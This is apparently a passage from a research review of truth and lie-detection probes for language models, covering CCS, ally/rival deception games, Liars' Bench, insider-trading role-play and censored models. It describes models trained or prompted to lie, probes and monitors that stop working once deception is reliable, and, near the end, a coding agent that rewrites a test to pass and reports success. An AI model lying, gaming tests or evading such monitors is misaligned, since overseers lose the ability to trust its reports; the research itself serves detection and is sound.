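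On rival trials, anyone who can predict Gemma's answer can reverse it to get the bit, so the reversed score doesn't show that the truth is represented separately from the false answer. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial is better evidence. Its labels equal the prescribed answer for allies and the opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern. The activations therefore seem to contain the bit in some form beyond these two. The cosine between this probe's direction and the first probe's was about 0.53 on Gemma, whereas it would be −1 if this probe were the first with its sign changed. However, Jayabahu didn't keep the second probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so we can't confirm that it works equally well for both kinds of user.

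The last two models in the table, Llama and Mistral, didn't show the reversal. Llama always told rivals that the bit was 1, and Mistral always told them it was 0, so each was wrong about half the time. Their error rates therefore look like those of models only partly trained to lie. Neither model needed to work out the opposite of the bit, which may be why there was no representation of the prescribed answer for the probes to track.

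Jayabahu also followed three Llama training runs in a simpler version of the game, where the model answers with the digit itself. The ally-fitted probe scored 1.000 until the model was giving false answers to at least 90% of rivals, and then its score collapsed. A monitor built this way would have stopped working once the model deceived reliably.

Reward training doesn't seem to be the cause. In eight pairs of models, each with one trained by reward and one instructed, every model played the simpler game perfectly, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair.

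### Frozen and refitted probes disagree

The ambiguity can also make a change of prompt look like a change in what the model represents. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B. When he refitted a probe on the ally trials for each version, the probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted with a reference version and kept frozen for the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

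The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under the most forceful instruction, which required the model to lie on every rival request. On the same trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so both would have passed the usual check on truthful examples.

Forceful wording did not remove the truth from the activations, since the frozen probe still found the bit there. The refitted scores alone could suggest otherwise. How often the model lied doesn't explain the difference in refitted scores, because another wording produced almost the same rate of lying (80.3% against 80.5%) and a refitted score of 0.998.

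### Limits of the game

Because the prompt states the bit, a probe may just find a copy that the model has carried forward. Jayabahu regards this as the most important limitation of the perfect scores, so he tried a version in which the model has to compute the bit. For instance, the prompt puts 74 items in one queue and 21 in another, and sets the bit to 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could find a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't just finding a copied token.

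But this Gemma gave false answers to only 54.5% of rivals and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to train a model by reward on this version failed. A reliably deceptive, reward-trained model and a perfect truth probe have therefore been found together only when the prompt states the bit. The direction for a stated bit also doesn't reliably transfer to inferred bits. When Jayabahu froze it and applied it to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, it scored as low as 0.282, although a refitted probe reached 1.000.

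The comparison between the two probes is also uneven, because the one fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including some false-answer trials labelled with the truth. Without a comparison using equal amounts of data, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may also have no labelled false-answer trials.

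Finally, a probe may decode a bit that the model doesn't believe or use. Jayabahu added each probe's direction, in varying amounts, to the activations of an instructed Gemma at layer 32 and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. With the ally-fitted direction, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93%. With the direction from the more accurate probe, which was fitted on both kinds of trial, it ranged only from 37% to 52%.

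### The same ambiguity in the CCS loss

Jayabahu's probes all had labels, so what follows about CCS, an unsupervised method, is an inference. Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features of a model are as logically consistent as truth. The prescribed answer seems to be one of those few, because only one answer to a yes-no question can be prescribed, just as only one can be true.

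Each of the two trials above becomes a contrast pair when its prompt is completed once with the letter for 1 and once with the letter for 0. The table gives the probabilities from two ideal probes, one for "this answer is true" and one for "this is the prescribed answer".

| Trial (the bit is 1) | Completed with | Truth probe | Prescribed-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 (x⁺) | 1 | 1 |
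| Ally | 0 (x⁻) | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 (x⁺) | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 (x⁻) | 0 | 1 |

On the rival trial, the CCS loss is

truth probe: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

prescribed-answer probe: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0

On the ally trial, both probes have the probabilities in the first of these lines, so their loss is zero there too. (A real probe can only come close, because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.) The loss doesn't distinguish imperfect probes either. Swapping a truth probe's two probabilities on every rival pair produces a probe for the prescribed answer with the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly corrected version of the loss. They show that any probe can be transformed, without changing the loss, into one that sorts the questions in any other way.

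An ideal probe for truth and an ideal probe for the prescribed answer give identical outputs on ally trials but differ on rival trials. With labels, adding rival trials is enough to rule out the prescribed answer. CCS uses no labels, so these trials provide no basis for choosing between the two features.

What CCS finds would then depend on which feature stands out more. The formula used earlier for CRC-TPC and random words shows how this could work, with the prescribed answer in place of the random word:

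φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) = s·t + k·u + noise

Here k is +1 if x⁺ is the prescribed answer and −1 if it isn't, and u is the effect of being prescribed. As before, s is +1 or −1 depending on whether x⁺ is true, and t is perpendicular to u. Assume also that the noise is small. On ally trials k = s, so every difference is s(t + u), and the probe finds the direction t + u. Applied unchanged to a rival trial, where k = −s, it gives the score

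(t + u) · s(t − u) = s(|t|² − |u|²)

The probe gets every rival trial right if t is longer than u, and every one wrong if u is longer. For example, if |t| = 1 and |u| = 2, the score is −3s.

If the probe is fitted on equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the method picks whichever vector is longer, just as it did with the random words. In this simplified case, the probe finds the truth only if t is longer than u, with or without the rival trials. Adding those trials also gives the probe another feature to pick up, the user's role, much as including Bob's questions may have led CCS to sort by name.

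None of this shows that the prescribed answer has a strong linear effect on contrast pairs. Jayabahu's probes found the prescribed answer just before the model replied, whereas CCS uses activations from after a candidate answer. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day experiment comes closer, because they recorded activations at the answer word, and their first supervised probe followed the answer the instruction called for. One could test this directly, with little compute, by fitting CCS on contrast pairs from ally trials, fixing its sign there, and reporting its accuracy on rival trials at every layer.

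### Would middle layers or more constraints help?

One reply is to probe an earlier layer, before the model has turned the truth into the prescribed answer, and results from the main game support this. In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe found the true bit up to layer 16 of 42, and in one run its accuracy fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. In the Llama training runs, the probe was always most accurate on held-out ally trials at a middle layer, and there it stayed at least 86% accurate on rival trials, even after the probe at the last layer had reversed. In these runs, you could therefore have chosen a good layer without any labelled rival trials.

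But the usable range of layers can be narrow. In the Llama model with adjusted settings, the ally-fitted probe reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32. Gemma may have had no usable range when it had to work out the bit. The ally-fitted probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at the seven layers Jayabahu sampled, although the probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in the later ones. Truth that takes many layers to compute may become available only when the prescribed answer does. The role-play conversations of Lampinen and colleagues also suggest this, since the reversal was present from about the first layers where their probe worked.

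A second reply is that unsupervised probes may have a useful bias toward the truth. On the Alice and Bob models, Mallen and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to the false answers, and they suggest building the same bias into a supervised probe. In the terms used above, t may have been longer than u in those models. Bob's errors also come from separate rules, such as judging a review by whether it contains certain positive words, rather than from reversing the true answer. In Jayabahu's game the false answer is always the opposite of the true one, which may make it easier for one direction to represent truth with allies and falsehood with rivals. The bias isn't universal, because many of Lampinen and colleagues' CCS probes fell below chance after a long conversation.

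More consistency constraints could help with one kind of falsehood. Suppose flag A is on and flag B is off, and a rival asks three questions.

| Question from a rival | Truth | Opposite of every true answer | Coherent false story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is flag A on? | Yes | No | No |
| Is flag B on? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are both on? | No | Yes | No |

A model that reverses every answer contradicts itself. If flag A is on and flag B is off, for example, it says that A is off and that both flags are on. CCS misses the contradiction because it checks each answer only against its own negation. A loss that also compared answers across related questions would penalise a probe that gave the reversed answers, if the model represents compound statements properly. This might well be enough to handle opposite-day instructions.

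It wouldn't be enough for the last column, where the false answers are as consistent with each other as the true ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in future unsupervised methods, because capable models can simulate other people's beliefs, which satisfy much the same consistency rules as the models' own knowledge. They also doubt that someone could list all the truth-like features and pick out the right one, since representing the views of many different groups helps a model predict internet text.

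Listing a few candidate directions may still be worthwhile. Schouten and Bloem's method ranks directions by how contrast-consistent they are, so it could show that a mixture of ally and rival trials contains two strong features rather than one. An experimenter could then choose between them with only a few rival trials with known answers, obtained by asking easy questions in the suspect context.

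Labels from a different, easier task are a weaker substitute. Canavan and colleagues combined such labels with unsupervised probing, and separately pooled several unsupervised predictors, hoping one would track truth. Both approaches sometimes outperformed existing methods on the study's difficult datasets, but not reliably.

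## From misled models to models that lie

Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie on purpose. Results for misled models are relevant to lying models only if lying and being misled look similar in the activations, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

### What a deliberate lie adds

A false answer is a deliberate lie only if it meets four conditions. The model must treat the opposite as true in other contexts, and it must still represent the opposite as true while it gives the false answer. The falsehood must also serve one of the model's aims, and nobody can have asked for it.

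Most researchers require less than this. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count as a lie any false output from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth, including misinformation it was told to give. *Did you lie?* also requires the model to know the statement is false in the context where it makes it, but does not require an intention to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

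The table checks the earlier kinds of test against the four conditions.

| Kind of test | Treats the opposite as true elsewhere | Represents it while answering | Serves an aim of the model | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd prefix | Mostly | Unclear, since CCS did worse on the decoder | No | Yes |
| False worked examples | Partly | Partly, in middle layers | No | Doubtful, since the examples imply a rule |
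| Fine-tuned errors (Bob) | Yes, with Alice | Mostly (supervised probes) | No evidence | No, training taught the errors |
| Instruction or persona | Yes | Often (supervised probes) | No | No |
| Reward for false answers | Yes, with allies | Yes (supervised probe) | Unclear | No, training rewarded them |

The reward-trained models come closest to having an aim, because false answers to rivals earned them points. But a fixed habit of reversing the bit whenever the user claims to be a rival would earn the same points. An experimenter could test for this by telling such a model that false answers now lose points. If the model kept giving them, that would suggest a habit.

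### Can a misled model stand in for a liar?

The best argument for using misled models is that a truth probe doesn't have to detect intentions. If a model represents the right answer separately from the answer it gives, a probe for the right answer could work whatever the reason for the false output. Misled models are also much easier to study, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can make the model give thousands of wrong ones. Someone studying real lies must first prove that the model is lying.

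In one respect, lying models may be easier to probe than misled ones. A lying model may need to keep track of the truth to avoid claims that its listener can check, while a model that merely copies a label does not. A probe could therefore fail on some misled models and still work on one that lies.

However, a misleading prompt gives a probe many things to detect besides truth, such as an unusual instruction or an answer that suits a persona. A probe that relies on one of these cues may fail when a model lies without being told to, because the cue may be missing. A model trained under pressure from a monitor may also behave differently from any of the models tested so far.

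CCS is also hard to use in practice because it needs a large set of contrast pairs, and a model hiding one thing may lie about only a handful of questions. Someone would probably have to fit the probe on ordinary questions and apply it unchanged to the suspicious ones. Many of Lampinen and colleagues' CCS probes failed in role-play conversations when applied this way.

Finally, a model can deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably do this with misleading statements. Even a perfect truth probe would classify such statements as true.

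### CCS on lies in role-play scenarios

Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, did test CCS on lies. They used 52 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the context leads the model to produce lies itself. Llama 3 8B wrote the replies. CCS classified 73% ± 12% of them correctly, compared with 79% ± 8% for supervised logistic regression and 95% ± 2% for a new supervised method called TTPD. (The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8% ± 1.5% for a linear classifier.)

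These are the most direct figures for an unsupervised probe on lies, and they are modest. The error margins for CCS and logistic regression overlap, so the test doesn't show that labels alone made much difference. The test is also small. With 52 independent cases, the sampling error on a score of 73% would be about 6 points. When the model plays a role, such as a salesperson, the lie serves the role's aim, which may not be the model's own.

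TTPD was designed around a problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had shown that supervised classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", fail on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues trace this to two truth-related directions in the activations. One, g, separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement, while the other, q, reverses when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form,

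effect of truth on the activations = s·g + s·n·q

where s is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Negation plays the same part here as the user's role did with allies and rivals. If g and q are perpendicular, a probe fitted only on affirmative statements gets negated ones wrong whenever q is longer than g.

A probe can therefore reverse without any misleading text. Fitting on both kinds of statement, with labels, lets TTPD separate the two directions.

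The scenarios in this test may also have been too short to reveal some failures. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that supervised truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones.

### Strategic deception and Liars' Bench

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested supervised probes on behaviour closer to deliberate lying. In one scenario, a model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

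They trained the probe on statements placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *Did you lie?*, they reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found that the published code set this threshold incorrectly. The code used the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average token score. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

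The original threshold was evidently too lenient. Correcting it doesn't change how the probe ranks responses, but it matters a lot to anyone using the probe as an alarm. Smith and colleagues question whether the model is trying to mislead the real user. The prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a bot called Alpha, so it may be playing a character who deceives a fictional boss.

Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of lies from open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some come from prompts and others from fine-tuning. One kind of fine-tuned model answers as though every user has a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another does badly on yes-no questions whenever the prompt contains one of a family of trigger phrases. In many of the benchmark's settings, supervised probes and a classifier based on follow-up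 questions scored near chance.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that existing detectors fail especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks on the same data, labeled, first using the text of the reply and then adding information from inside the model. Access to the layer nearest the output was crucial, but deeper layers added little. More access didn't always help on kinds of lie missing from the training data.

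One prompt in Liars' Bench seems to give the model a real reason to lie. The user asks a question about viruses and says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, while a wrong one will make the project fail. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this. The prompt also demanded a single letter, so the wrong answer may have been a way to refuse while obeying the format.

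### Models with verified beliefs

A fine-tuned model that states a falsehood may have come to treat it as true, or may have only learned to produce the words automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model believes that the user is female and denies it when asked. The new models write out their reasoning before they answer.

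To verify the belief, they kept only the lies whose written reasoning clearly showed it. They also tested some of the models indirectly. For example, a model that takes the user to be female should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", with a feminine ending. In a range of unfamiliar situations like this, the gender models behaved as intended 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. A similar model from Liars' Bench, trained to assume a male user, did so 49% of the time. None should reach 100%, because many questions can be answered sensibly without assuming a gender.

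The table compares the detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector (all supervised) | Median balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
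| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The two probes rank lies above honest answers equally well on the trained models, but the threshold works much worse for the probe in the first row. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If it also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52.

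To test whether fine-tuning was the cause, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the gender lies instead. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had made these lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted lies, so they probably don't work well on this kind of lie, however it is produced.

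A separate language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected the lies by checking that same reasoning. More generally, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires a way to detect lies, so experiments can include only lies that some method already detects.

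These models meet the first two conditions better than any of the misled models do, because they state the true belief in their reasoning and then contradict it in their answer. It is doubtful whether they meet the other two. The researchers first wrote a system prompt that specified the hidden behaviour and how the model should respond to questions about it. They then trained the model, without the prompt, on lightly edited versions of the resulting answers. In effect, this moved the request to lie from the prompt into the training data, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably still resemble prompted ones.

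Better training data may improve the probes. For the same seven kinds of model, *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares the "Did you lie?" probe, trained on answers about which country a city is in, with supervised probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Neither study tested CCS, so the results don't show whether an unsupervised probe would lose accuracy in the same way.

### Models trained to censor political facts

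Researchers can sometimes study a model that already gives false answers instead of building one. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the final test. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts supplied by an uncensored model.

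The censored models sometimes answer these questions correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked them to classify their own responses as true or false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. Supervised linear probes achieved similar accuracy with fewer resources. They were trained on material about truthfulness that had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so they can't simply have learned to recognise official phrases. The study doesn't highlight any unsupervised probes.

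This is the most realistic of these tests, and nobody in the conversation asks for the false answer. It is still unclear whether the models are lying. A model trained on conflicting accounts might give either one without treating it as the truth. The models can recognise a false answer in a new prompt, but this doesn't show that they represented the answer as false while writing it. The censorship also seems to serve the developer's aim, and the models may only have learned which answers to give.

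### When a probe and the output disagree

Deception is only one possible explanation when a probe is correct and the model's output is wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with those of supervised linear probes on three sets of questions. They sorted the disagreements by how much probability the model and the probe each gave to the right answer. The table illustrates three of their categories with invented probabilities.

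| Output's probability for the right answer | Probe's probability for the right answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | "Deception" |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | Confabulation |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | Heterogeneity |

In all three rows, an ordinary accuracy score counts the probe as right and the output as wrong. Only the first row resembles a lie, because the probe and the output are both confident and disagree. In the second, the output is confidently wrong and the probe only slightly favors the right answer. In the third, the probe does well on a question where the output is uncertain. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because such a disagreement is necessary for a lie of this kind but does not prove one.

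They found many such cases only in CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where GPT-J's output was 50.4% accurate and the probe 71.0%. The probe also made many errors there. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the probe was 88.6% accurate and the output 84.1%, but confident contradictions between the two were rare. A suitably weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate. The output must therefore have contained useful information that the probe missed, which is hard to explain if the probe detected the truth and the output misrepresented it.

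Training explains part of the probes' advantage. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. Its output then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on the third dataset. Unsupervised CCS has no such advantage over the output.

Nobody had tried to mislead these two models, so the proportions may not apply to UnifiedQA after the absurd prefix. But CCS's 12.9-point lead there is also a difference in accuracy, and it includes questions on which the probe, the output or both were unsure. Sorting the disagreements between probe and output by confidence would show how many resemble a lie.

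### Do probes find beliefs at all?

A model can lie only if it has something like a belief to contradict. Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs because they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

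Levinstein and Herrmann are more sceptical about the probes. In earlier work, they tested CCS and a supervised method and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They used LLaMA 30B, according to the short version of that work, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. They also argued that such methods would probably fail even if models do have beliefs, because a probe can separate true from false statements in its test data by finding something other than belief.

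In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate and coherent, that it should work uniformly, and that the model should use it in deciding what to output. They treat these requirements as matters of degree. The consistency loss in CCS enforces only a small part of coherence, and the reversals in chat models count against uniformity, at least across contexts.

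Whether a model uses the information a probe detects is especially relevant to lying, because a deliberate liar uses the true answer to choose the false one. A probe's high accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses this information. In the game with allies and rivals, the direction of the more accurate supervised probe had less effect on the model's answers.

Smith and colleagues take a more behavioural view, on which a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the model does. On this view, a model could have a belief that no simple direction in its activations represents. They compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, although no part of the program represents that attack. A model might likewise lie regularly without any common internal sign of lying. This is a bigger problem for deception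 probes than for truth probes, which need only a sign of what is true. But a truth probe would also fail if the model represented truth differently in each context.

### Deciding whether a model is lying

Even with a good probe, researchers would need confirmed lies to test it on, and Smith and colleagues argue that they currently lack them. One problem is distinguishing strategic deception from a learned response. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works, without considering what its owner will believe. Smith and colleagues think the same is probably true of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a particular name. If so, the Bob models are poor examples of strategic deception, however well a probe recovers the right answers from them.

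A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they prompted it to be a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, asking it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere. Contradictory answers in two contexts are therefore weak evidence that a model lied. The same problem applies to the "default belief" that von Klinski and colleagues used to label persona answers.

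For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings by asking models a question neutrally and then again under pressure. When another model reviewed the apparent lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect the lies, which is a supervised method but not a probe. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

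A researcher can avoid some of these difficulties by looking for statements the model knows are false instead of for deceptive intent. Looking for such statements is also closer to what a truth probe does. Smith and colleagues agree that these cases are easier to produce, but point out that the researcher still has to know what the model believes in that context. They see more promise in models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that it always passes and then reports that the program works, its actions are better evidence of what it knew than a second, contradictory statement would be.
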